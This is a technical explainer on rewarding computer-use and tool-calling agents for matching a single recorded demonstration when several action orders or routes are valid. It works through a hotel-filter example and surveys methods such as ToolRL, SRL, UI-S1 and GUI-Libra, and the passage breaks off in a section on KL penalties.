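# Rewarding agent steps for matching a demonstration when many routes are correct

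## Step rewards, demonstrations and tasks with many correct routes

Web, computer-use and tool-calling agents are language models that operate software for people. A web agent works in a browser, a computer-use agent works on a whole desktop or phone, and a tool-calling agent sends structured requests to programs such as a calendar or a flight database. Developers often train these agents on recordings of people doing the same tasks, and one common training signal rewards the agent whenever its next action matches the recorded one. But many tasks have more than one correct next action, and a correct action that isn't in the recording earns nothing. Researchers have responded in four ways. Some keep rewarding matches, some trust matches but give mismatches less weight, some widen the set of actions that earn a reward, and some score what the action achieves.

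### The agent loop and the demonstration

The *state* of the software includes which page is open, what the forms contain and what is in the database behind them. At each step, the agent observes this state, usually through a screenshot or the page's underlying code, and picks an *action*, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing text. The software then moves to a new state. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress that a screenshot shows only part of the state, so the agent also needs the history of what it has seen and done. The whole sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* maps the history so far to probabilities over next actions, and training changes the policy.

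A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert, an ordinary user or a stronger model produced while completing the task. For the dataset *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to invent tasks for 137 popular websites and carry them out in a browser that logged each step as a page element and an operation on it (click, type or select). The researchers checked the 2,411 recordings, discarded 61 and cut extraneous steps from 187, leaving 2,350 tasks with an average of 7.3 actions. Each task has one person's route, and the action on that route at a given state is the *reference action*. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open framework for computer-use agents, describes earlier benchmarks of this kind as typically having a single correct action per step.

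### One reward at the end, or one for every step

Reinforcement learning has a policy make many attempts at a task, then makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. The obvious reward for an agent is task success, such as 1 for a completed booking and 0 for anything else. Hu and colleagues put typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps went wrong. This reward is also slow to collect, because each step in a live interface takes half a second to two seconds by their estimate. Some mistakes, like an unintended purchase, are also hard to undo.

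A *step reward* scores a single action. It can come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model that rates individual steps. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines the ideal rating as the expected return, which is the reward the agent can expect to collect if it takes this action and then follows its current policy. Estimating the expected return takes many complete runs. Choudhury's experiments on a text game used 10,000 per round of training.

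Comparison with a demonstration needs no runs at all. The trainer shows the agent a recorded state, asks for the next action, and checks it against the reference action. In the notation of Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } a = \tilde a(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\tilde a(s)$ is the demonstrated action. Real implementations usually add up partial scores for the action's type, text and coordinates. Evaluation can work the same way. *Offline* evaluation compares actions with recorded ones at recorded states, while *online* evaluation lets the agent act and checks whether it completes the task.

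A common algorithm for turning these scores into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

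Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The method is attractive mainly because the group's average replaces the separate value model that the older algorithm PPO has to train. Advantages are relative to the group, so if all the answers score the same, the numerators are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

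The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages in groups where nearly all answers get the same score, because the standard deviation is small. If four of eight answers score 1 and four score 0, each answer that scores 0 gets an advantage of −1. If seven score 1, the one that scores 0 gets −2.65.

*DeepSeekMath* also includes a step-by-step version, in which a process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a sampled solution and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point onward. Training on demonstrations usually takes less of what follows into account. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, each recorded step is a separate prompt, and the group consists of $G$ candidate actions for that one state. The agent executes none of these actions, so the calculation leaves out whatever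 would have happened afterwards.

### Where the other correct actions come from

Yang and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ for the *valid action set*, which contains every action that correctly advances the task from state $s$, whether or not anyone demonstrated it. The reference action is one member. If it is the only member, an action is correct exactly when it matches the reference. If there are others, an action that matches is still correct, but one that doesn't match may be correct too. They call this *partial verifiability*. A correct action that the check marks wrong is a *false negative*. Valid actions other than the reference have four main sources.

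Independent steps can go in any order. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Mind2Web. In their example, a shopper looking for black shoes in size 10 can set either the size filter or the colour filter first. Order matters when one step depends on another. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for tool-calling agents, distinguishes two kinds of dependence that require an order from habits that don't. An action may need a state that an earlier one creates, as when a user must log in before seeing an account, or a value that an earlier one returns, such as a customer number from a search. People tend to look at an item before putting it in the cart, but they don't have to.

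For tool calling, *ParaAgent* (2026) used language models to judge which tools in a library of 50,011 depend on which others. The models' votes produced 43,087 links in which one tool requires something the other provides, and 104,416 (about 71% of the total) in which the order is not mandatory and may vary with the task. These are models' judgments about pairs of tools, so they give little direct evidence of how many steps in a real task could be reordered.

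Interfaces also tend to offer several ways to do the same thing. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, give the example of opening a file, which takes either a double-click or a single click followed by the Enter key. A command is also often available from a menu, a toolbar and a keyboard shortcut. These methods can take different numbers of actions. Double-clicking takes one and selecting then pressing Enter takes two, so if the agent and the recording open the file differently, their later steps no longer line up.

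On a larger scale, routes through a site or a set of tools also vary. One person clicks a shortcut to a web page and another types its address. An agent looking for a colleague's phone number might query a contacts tool or search old email. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that success on the web therefore depends on keeping to the user's intent across navigation choices, not on reproducing one sequence of interactions. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) notes that human annotators cannot write down every route in advance, and that agents often need exploratory steps that no recording contains.

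The remaining source is interchangeable arguments and wording within a single action. Any point on a button presses the button, and "hotels Lisbon" should find much the same pages as "Lisbon hotels". Even "exact" matching rules allow some of this variation. *MAGA* (2026), a training method for agents on several platforms, accepts a click if its distance from the reference point is within 0.07 times the screen's shorter side, which is about 76 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels high. It accepts typed text that is identical to the reference or has a token F1 (a measure of word overlap) above 0.5.

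The user's instruction can limit which routes are correct. The grading rules in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) accept any path through the interface unless the task specifies one, and treat order as required only when the instruction makes it so. That seems the right default, and it means the set of valid actions depends on both the state and the instruction.

### A hotel search with three filters

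Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon with breakfast, a pool and free cancellation. The results page has a checkbox for each, and ticking one does not affect the others. The demonstrator ticked breakfast, then pool, then cancellation. There are six possible orders, and all of them lead to the same list.

Now take a flawless agent. At every point it ticks one of the boxes still needed, with equal probability for each. An evaluator scores it offline, at the demonstrator's own states. With no box ticked, three actions are correct and one matches, so the agent matches a third of the time. With breakfast ticked, it matches half the time. With breakfast and pool ticked, only cancellation remains and it always matches. The average is

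$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) = \frac{11}{18} \approx 61\%.$$

For $n$ independent filters, the same argument gives a match rate of $H_n/n$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ is the $n$th harmonic number. With six filters, the flawless agent matches the demonstration 41% of the time.

The figure is even lower if the evaluator lets the agent follow its own path and compares its actions with the demonstrator's position by position. At each position, the agent applies the same filter as the demonstrator with probability $1/n$, so it matches one step per task on average, however many filters there are.

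| Independent filters | Correct orders | Match rate at the demonstrator's states | Match rate by position on the agent's own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 61% | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 52% | 25% |
| 6 | 720 | 41% | 17% |

The agent behind these numbers completes every task.

Equal probabilities are an assumption, and real agents tend to favor certain orders. An agent that always works down the page will match every step of a demonstrator who did the same. An agent that works up the page is just as correct, but at the demonstrator's states it matches only the last step, or one in three. Real tasks also contain steps with no alternative. Adding four of these to the three filters, for a total close to the Mind2Web average, raises the random-order agent's match rate from 61% to 83%. The practical effect depends on how much of a typical task can be done in more than one way,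 which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

In the same example, suppose the agent samples nine actions at the first state, three for each filter. The breakfast clicks score 1 and the other six score 0, so the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47. GRPO then gives each breakfast click an advantage of +1.41 and each pool or cancellation click −0.71, although all nine actions were correct. If one of those six clicks had instead closed the browser, its advantage would also have been −0.71.

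### How early work in mathematics labelled steps

Step-level supervision of language models developed in mathematics, where this problem was much smaller. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to read model-written solutions to competition problems and label each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and everything else was negative. The labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. Every step of an unusual method could therefore be labelled positive. Under the same rules, a labeller would presumably mark "pool first" as positive.

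A PRM trained on the labels picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when it had many candidates to choose from, and it beat a reward model trained only on final results. Lightman and colleagues used it to select among finished solutions, not to train the solver. But the dataset took about 800,000 human judgements on 75,000 solutions, from labellers who first had to pass a screening test. *ToolComp* (2025) applied the approach to tool-calling agents. Annotators marked whether each step was a reasonable action towards the answer, and rewrote it if it was not. So it is possible to judge an agent's steps on their merits, but demonstrations are attractive because the recordings already exist and comparing steps with them takes almost no work.

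### Three ways to label a step

An *exact match* label is positive when the action's type, target and text agree with the reference action within fixed tolerances. Under this rule, the agent that ticks the pool box first gets a zero.

A *semantic equivalence* label is positive when the action has the same effect or meaning as a reference action, even if its wording, arguments or form differ. Clicking the word "Breakfast" instead of the checkbox beside it now passes, but ticking the pool box first still fails unless someone has added that action as another reference.

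An *outcome-backed* label is based on what happens after the action, such as successful execution, the final state or the success of the task. Ticking the pool box first counts as correct because all six orders produce the same list, but confirming this requires running the software or predicting its response.

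## The case for rewarding agreement with the demonstrated action

The exact match is the easiest of these labels to produce, and the case for it is stronger than the hotel example might suggest. It scores every step, and a matching action is nearly always correct, apart from errors in the recordings. An agent also needs only one working way to filter the hotels, not all six.

### Cheap and frequent feedback

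Training in live software requires a working copy of each application and a way to check whether each task succeeded. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who developed the *UI-S1* method for training phone agents, argue that building both for new applications can take more work than collecting good demonstrations. Training on recorded demonstrations also avoids interruptions from login prompts, CAPTCHAs and network failures.

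The second advantage is that the agent gets useful feedback more often. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds 1.2% of the time. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, all eight fail 91% of the time, and then the agent learns nothing from the reward. If the trainer instead scores eight candidate actions at one recorded state, the group contains both right and wrong actions 83% of the time.

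### Matching a screen action

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, use a simple reward with three parts:

$$r = r^f + r^t + r^v$$

The first part of the reward is 1 if the output has the required format, and the second is 1 if the action type (click, type, scroll and so on) matches the recorded one. The third compares the action's details with the recorded ones. UI-S1 and its successor EMPO, described in *Experience-driven Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for GUI Agents* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), weight the three parts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The type counts only if the format is right, and the details count only if both the format and type are right.

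| Action | Details score in HiconAgent | Details score in EMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 minus the distance from the recorded point | 1 if inside an enlarged box around the target, or within a fixed distance of the recorded point |
| Type text | 1 if word overlap (F1) exceeds 0.5 | 1 if the texts agree under a relaxed comparison |
| Scroll or swipe | 1 if the direction agrees | 1 if the direction agrees |
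| Wait or finish | 1 if the type agrees | 1 if the type agrees |

Suppose the hotel site's checkboxes are stacked, with the pool box 6% of the screen's height below the breakfast box. The demonstrator ticked breakfast, and the agent ticks pool. EMPO's rule gives the agent's click 0.5 for format and type, assuming it falls outside the tolerance. HiconAgent's rule gives the same click 2.94 out of 3, if coordinates run from 0 to 1, because the boxes are close together.

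GRPO can cancel this apparently generous partial credit. If a group contains three breakfast clicks scored 3 and six pool clicks scored 2.94, the advantages are +1.41 and −0.71, the same as with scores of 1 and 0. Partial credit helps only when the group also contains a lower-scoring click. With three breakfast clicks, four pool clicks and one click on the button that closes the browser, in the far corner of the screen, the pool clicks get an advantage of about +0.28 and the last click gets −2.6. Clicks on a smoking-rooms checkbox in the same position as the pool box would also have got +0.28, so the credit is for being near the recorded click.

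### Matching a tool call

Tool calls have more structure to compare. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score a turn's predicted calls $P$ against the reference calls $G$ in three ways. The name score is the number of tool names the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

The parameter-name score applies the same ratio to the parameter names of each reference call and the predicted call paired with it, and adds up the results. The value score is the number of parameters whose values are identical. The maximum total is

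$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{G_j \in G} |\text{keys}(G_j)|,$$

which is one point for the tool names, one per reference call for its parameter names, and one per parameter for its value. The program tries the possible pairings of predicted and reference calls, takes the highest total, $R_{\max}$, and rescales it:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The result runs from −3 to 3, and correct formatting adds 1.

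Suppose the reference turn contains two calls with one parameter each. One checks the user's calendar for Friday, and the other searches for hotels in Lisbon. The maximum total is 5 points. An agent that writes the calls in the opposite order still gets the full reward of 3, because the pairing ignores order. If it writes "Lisboa" instead of "Lisbon", it loses one of the five points and its reward is 1.8. If it makes only the calendar call and leaves the hotel search for its next turn, its reward is 0.

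The pairing works only within a turn. Qian and colleagues cut longer recordings into single turns and put the recorded history in the prompt. If the demonstrator checked the calendar in one turn and searched for hotels in the next, an agent that searches for hotels first gets −3, even though neither call depends on the other.

Training on 4,000 examples with this matching reward worked well for most of the models. It raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, from 42.0% to 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a broad test of tool calling. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference text, lowered the score to 36.5% when it used the same examples. A Llama model did no better with the matching reward than with fine-tuning (44.1% against 44.2%). Partial credit seems to matter, since the smallest Qwen model's score fell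 from 46.2% to 36.7% when the reward required the whole set of calls to match exactly.

Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, tests the position better because it scores only the final answer. Training raised the 7B model's score from 69.6% to 72.0% and the 1.5B model's from 20.8% to 44.0%, so learning to match reference calls did not stop the models from finding answers by their own routes. The models did much worse on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, where order across turns can matter. The 7B model reached 18.1%, and none of the smaller models passed 4%. These had scored 1% or less before training, though, so the reward may not be the cause of their low scores.

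### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies matching to problems that a small model almost never solves. Rewarding only the final answer fails on such problems because every attempt in the group is wrong. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy a long solution token by token, and small models tend to overfit.

Their method, SRL, splits an expert solution of $N$ steps into $N-1$ exercises. In each exercise, the model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, and must produce the next one. It first reasons in its own words, which the reward ignores, and then commits to an action. The reward is the similarity between this action and the expert's:

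$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two texts. $M$ is the total length of the stretches they share, which the program finds by taking the longest one and then searching for more on either side of it. Output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Training uses GRPO and discards groups whose rewards hardly vary.

This measure compares characters, not meaning. If the expert wrote "x > 1", the equivalent "1 < x" scores 0.2 and the incorrect "x < 1" scores 0.8. "Hotels Lisbon" and "Lisbon hotels" would score about 0.5 (ignoring capitals), although their word-overlap F1 would be 1. So the claim that a match is trustworthy applies only to full matches, not to high similarity scores.

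Deng and colleagues found that their method performed better when they also gave the model the title of the step it had to write. The title narrows the possible next steps by showing which route the expert took, so the model is less likely to lose reward for choosing another.

For mathematics, they took 1,000 hard problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, held back 60 for validation, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest. The table gives the reported averages on four sets of competition-level problems.

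| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| R³ (final answers, starting partway through the expert's solution) | 26.6 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 28.3 |

SRL's gains are real but small. Its seven listed scores average 26.9, not 27.6, barely ahead of R³, a method that uses the demonstrations without rewarding agreement with them. SRL also depends on discarding the uninformative groups, and scored 24.7 without doing so. Dividing the solution into steps helped too, since the average was 25.9 when the researchers scored the similarity of the whole solution at once. The best result came from training on matches first and final answers second, and the same sequence raised a 3B model from 16.4 to 19.5.

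In the software experiment, which is closer to agent work, each action is a command the agent sends to the computer. The researchers split 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs, all with verified fixes, into 134,000 steps. The 7B model trained on these steps was tested on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bug reports. It fixed 14.8% of the bugs when told which files to edit and 8.6% when it had to find them. The starting model fixed 5.8% and 3.2%, and SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same starting model, fixed 8.4% and 4.2%.

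A programmer can usually look for a bug in many ways, so this result is good evidence that a reward tied to one expert's commands can improve an agent's own results. It is weaker evidence that matching those commands works better than fine-tuning, because SWE-Gym-7B came from an earlier project with its own recordings, and the researchers don't report a model fine-tuned on their own 5,000 recordings.

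### Continuing along the recording

Ordinary step-by-step training always shows the agent the expert's history, but in use the agent sees its own past actions and reasoning, which can look quite different. UI-S1 uses what Lu and colleagues call semi-online rollouts to try to close this gap without a live device.

The agent starts at the first recorded screen and chooses an action. If the action matches the expert's, the trainer shows the agent the next recorded screen and keeps the agent's own action and reasoning in the history. If it doesn't match, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, so a "patch" replaces the agent's action with the expert's and the rollout continues from the next recorded screen. The patch can omit the reasoning, take it from another model, or have the agent write it with the expert's action as a hint. The trainer limits the number of patches, and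 once that limit is reached, a mismatch ends the rollout.

UI-S1 also gives an action credit for what follows it. Its return is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t_{\text{end}}} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the matching reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the final version, and the sum stops at the first mismatch. The training compares these returns across rollouts at the same step, and also compares the rollouts as wholes.

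In the hotel search, an agent that ticks breakfast, pool and cancellation in the recorded order gets a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 for its first click. An agent that ticks pool first gets 0.5, for format and type. The patch then changes the history to show that the agent ticked breakfast, and the agent continues from the screen with breakfast ticked. This lets training use the rest of the recording, but the agent never sees the screen with only pool ticked, and nothing checks whether its own route would have led to the right list.

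Patching does save a lot of the recording. A flawless agent that picks filters at random reaches the end in one out of six rollouts with no patches, two out of three with one patch, and all of them with two.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in live Android apps. With 1,000 recorded tasks for reinforcement learning, they got these results from a 7B model:

| Training | AndroidWorld success |
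|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step matching with the expert's history | 15.7% |
| Semi-online matching | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then semi-online matching | 34.0% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning rewarded agreement with the same recordings, but only the semi-online version produced a large improvement. This suggests that some of the poor results of matching come from how trainers use the recordings rather than from the comparison itself. In Lu and colleagues' later ablations, success was 18.6% without the rollouts over several turns and 27.6% without credit for later steps. Removing the patches had a smaller effect, lowering success from 34.0% to 30.0%, or about five tasks, and allowing unlimited patches gave 34.5%. They also trained on 1,000 desktop recordings and tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of live desktop tasks, where the starting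 model scored 2.3%, step-by-step matching 10.9% and EMPO 17.1%.

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a detour more harshly. It samples several actions at every recorded state, links them into candidate trajectories, and cuts each trajectory at the first action that fails the comparison. Only the steps before the cut can earn positive credit, and the failed step gets a penalty. An agent that starts with the pool box would therefore earn no positive credit. The model still reached 33.7% on AndroidWorld after training on 15,000 recorded tasks with no live interaction.

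### Training a process reward model on matches

Labels from matching can also train a PRM, which then scores actions that no one has compared with a recording. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this for phone and web agents in *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation*. They gave every demonstrated action a label of 1. They also had models such as GPT-4o propose actions at recorded states, and labelled those actions automatically.

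The labelling rule in the paper's appendix checks whether an action matches the demonstration, although the paper describes the labels as reflecting the action's effectiveness, not merely its similarity to the demonstration. The action type and details must agree with the recording. A click passes if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded point, or if both points lie in the same box after the box is enlarged to 240% of its original size. Under this rule, clicking the pool box counts as a match for the breakfast box 6% away, and so would clicking any wrong button in the same place. Loose tolerances accept some valid alternatives, but they make a match less trustworthy.

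When the agent runs, it proposes three actions and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. On recorded phone tasks, this raised GPT-4o's rate of matching actions from 34.3% to 38.9%. In a live test of 120 tasks, with people judging completion, the success rate rose from 40.3% to 58.1%, so the PRM clearly learned something useful about completing tasks from the matching labels. Hu and colleagues also report that the PRM classified 78.8% of 500 steps correctly, but the test used recorded actions and random ones, which are much easier to tell apart than valid alternatives and plausible mistakes.

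A PRM may also give partial credit to an action where an individual label gives none. It is trained to minimize squared error, so its best prediction is the average label. If half the demonstrators tick breakfast first and half tick pool first, an ideal PRM trained on comparisons with both groups gives each action about 0.5 and an action that no one takes close to 0.

### Why one good route may be enough

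The same reasoning applies to the agent's policy. At a state $s$, let $p(a \mid s)$ be the share of demonstrators who take action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the agent takes it. With an all-or-nothing match, the expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(a \mid s).$$

The expected reward for matching the demonstration is linear in the agent's probabilities, so moving probability from a less popular action to a more popular one always increases it. It is highest when the agent always takes the most frequently demonstrated action. If 50% of people tick breakfast first, 30% pool and 20% cancellation, the agent gets the highest expected reward by always ticking breakfast first.

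The most popular action is normally a valid one. Suppose three valid actions are equally popular. Even if all the demonstrators who err make the same mistake, it becomes the most popular action only when more than a quarter of demonstrators make it. The agent may end up with only one of the six routes, but it still finds the hotel. On this view, the low match rate of the random-order agent is mostly a problem for evaluation, and training can fix it by making the agent more predictable, with no loss of task success.

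This argument depends on the reward being all-or-nothing. If the reward instead falls with distance from the demonstrated click, as in HiconAgent, and half the demonstrators click one button while half click another, every point on the line between the buttons has the same expected reward as the buttons, including the blank space. Rewarding text similarity has a related problem, because the text with the highest average similarity to several correct answers may be wrong.

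GRPO also doesn't maximize this exact sum, because it divides by the standard deviation. For large groups, and leaving aside the limits that it places on each update, the quantity it increases is

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s)\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

With a 60–40 split between two actions, the best policy still always takes the more popular one. But with three equally popular actions, an even mixture gives 1.23 and any single action gives 1.05, so GRPO would keep all three. If the recordings show several routes, training may discard fewer of them than the simpler formula implies.

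### Demonstrators who disagree

Both formulas assume that the training data show what demonstrators as a whole would do. The data usually contain only one recording for any given state, so a valid click that differs from the recorded action scores no better than closing the browser.

The reward distinguishes correct actions from wrong ones only over many recordings. Suppose the agent samples ten actions: three clicks on each of three filters and one that closes the browser. If each filter is the recorded action a third of the time, the average advantage of every filter click is +0.07, while closing the browser always gets −0.65. Unpredictable demonstrators therefore make the reward noisy, but they don't make it favor wrong actions. The noise averages out if the model meets many states that look alike to it but have different recorded actions. Mind2Web has about 17 tasks per website, so averaging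 out the noise depends heavily on the model generalizing across sites.

Free text is harder to match. If a message could have 20 equally common wordings and only an exact copy counts, even the best policy matches 5% of the time. In 66% of cases, a group of eight attempts then contains no match, and the reward contributes nothing. A word-overlap threshold helps when the wordings share most of their words, but not when people phrase the same request quite differently.

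The most common action can also be wrong for a particular user if the screen hides part of the state. Suppose the page has scrolled past the filters. Most demonstrators who reached this point had already ticked all three, so their most common next action was to open a hotel. An agent that has ticked only two should scroll back, but it needs its history to know that.

### Leaving the recorded states

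The argument for the most popular action applies only at states that demonstrators visited. An agent that matches the recording 95% of the time at each step has a 69% chance of staying on the recorded route for a task of Mind2Web's average length, and an 8% chance over 50 steps. On long tasks it will almost always end up somewhere the recording didn't go. A valid detour may leave it in a good state, but it has had no training from a matching reward there. If it left the route by mistake, it needs to recover, and recordings of experts contain few examples of recovery.

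The AndroidWorld results are consistent with this concern. Step-by-step matching raised the 7B model's accuracy on recorded steps from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success rate rose by less than one percentage point. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, another phone agent, matched the recordings on 69.2% of steps and completed 16.4% of the live tasks. UI-S1's final model matched slightly fewer steps, 68.2%, but completed twice as many tasks.

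Agreement over a whole sequence predicts success better than agreement on single steps. Lu and colleagues built a test in which the agent keeps its own history and the attempt ends at the first mismatch. Across six models, scores on this test explained 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, compared with 47% for ordinary step accuracy. This supports matching, because the test predicted success well even though it counts every valid detour as a failure. But six models is a small sample, one of them is the researchers' own, and the test explained much less of the variation on two other live benchmarks (58% and 37%).

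In these experiments, 7B agents trained by matching without live interaction reached about 34% on AndroidWorld. Zhou and colleagues list 66.4% for GUI-Owl-7B, a same-sized agent whose training included live interaction, and 49.1% for UI-Venus-Navi-7B, which used only recorded data but several times as much of it. These models differ in their starting points and data as well as their rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to matching alone.

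## Trusting matches and discounting mismatches

GUI-Libra, the training recipe that Yang and colleagues released in February 2026, also compares each action with a single recorded one, but it treats only a match as firm evidence. A mismatch may be a mistake or a step on another good route, so training gives it less weight. This needs no extra data, because nobody has to list the other correct actions or run the software.

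### A reward that is reliable in one direction

With $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ as the set of valid actions and $\tilde r(s,a)$ as the matching reward, partial verifiability means that

$$\tilde r(s,a)=1 \Rightarrow a\in\mathcal{A}^*(s), \quad\text{but}\quad \tilde r(s,a)=0 \not\Rightarrow a\notin\mathcal{A}^*(s).$$

Trusting matches assumes that the recorded action is valid, but Yang and colleagues found a wrong action type or wrong coordinates in roughly 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks.

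GUI-Libra's own reward gives 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.9 if the action type, text and click location all match the recording, with no partial credit. The text matches if its word-overlap F1 is above 0.5, and the click matches if it lands inside the recorded element's box.

### From matching a recording to finishing the task

Yang and colleagues use this definition to work out when a good match rate implies that an agent will complete live tasks. Their bound is

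$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H\cdot C\cdot(1 - M_{\text{off}} - \eta).$$

- $J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M_{\text{off}}$ is the offline match rate, meaning the probability that the agent takes the recorded action, averaged over the recorded states.
- $\eta$ is the probability, averaged over the same states, that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one.
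- $C$ measures how far the agent's own states differ from the recorded ones. At each step, divide the probability that the agent is in a given state by that state's share of the recordings. $C$ is the largest such ratio.

The proof assumes that an attempt fails only if at least one action was invalid, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps. At a recorded state, the chance of an invalid action is what remains after matches and valid alternatives, or $1 - M_{\text{off}} - \eta$. The agent may visit some states more often than they appear in the recordings, and multiplying by $C$ allows for the worst case.

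In a task with $H = 10$ and $C = 1$, an agent might match the recording on 61% of steps, take another valid action on 38%, and make a mistake on 1%. The bound then guarantees success at least 90% of the time. This is nearly exact, since ten independent steps with a 1% error rate would succeed 90.4% of the time.

Someone who has only the recordings knows the 61% but not the 38%. Setting the unknown $\eta$ to zero gives a lower bound of $1 - 10 \times 0.39 = -2.9$, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. The flawless agent in the hotel search had a match rate of 61%, but an agent that gets every mismatched step wrong could have the same rate.

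Even an improvement in the match rate can be misleading. In an example from the paper, one agent takes the recorded action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% of the time and an invalid action 10% of the time. For a second agent, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The second agent's match rate is twice as high, but it succeeds on this one-step task 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. The match rate ranks agents reliably only if $\eta$ and $C$ are about the same for all of them.

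$C = 1$ is an optimistic value. If each of the ten steps has its own screen, each screen makes up a tenth of the recording, but an agent that follows the recording is certain to be on a given step's screen at that step. This makes $C = 10$ and lowers the guarantee from 90% to zero. The flaw is more in the definition of $C$ than in the idea, because the same proof works if $C$ is computed from the agent's visits averaged over the whole attempt, which brings it back to 1.

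A second assumption, that the agent never enters a state missing from the recordings, is harder to repair. $C$ is undefined in such states, and valid alternatives often lead to them. With a single recording of the hotel search, ticking pool first is enough to reach one. The bound therefore covers only alternatives that rejoin the recorded route immediately, like clicking the word "Breakfast" instead of its checkbox, and detours that another recording includes.

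With realistic numbers, the bound usually guarantees nothing. GUI-Libra's 8B model matches 64.3% of actions on a cleaned sample of AndroidControl when it sees only the overall goal. For a 20-step task and $C = 1$, the bound rises above zero only if at least 31% of the model's actions are valid alternatives. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why match rates mislead than for predicting success.

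### Eight first clicks

The same ambiguity affects training, as the group of nine hotel clicks showed. Now suppose the agent samples eight first actions, one of them a real mistake. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives these GRPO advantages:

| First action | Times sampled | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick breakfast (recorded) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Tick pool or free cancellation | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
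| Close the browser | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training makes five actions less likely, and four of them were correct. If all three filters had counted as correct, the seven valid clicks would have received +0.38 and closing the browser −2.65. GUI-Libra's credit for formatting makes no difference here, because the normalization cancels it.

### Staying close to the starting model

The first remedy is a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. During reinforcement learning, the trainer applies a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference policy, which here is the model after supervised fine-tuning on the recordings. Many recent training recipes omit the penalty to save computation.

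Yang and colleagues argue that it controls both of the unknowns in their bound. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, then

$$\eta \le \bar\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}, \qquad C \le C_{\text{ref}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}.$$

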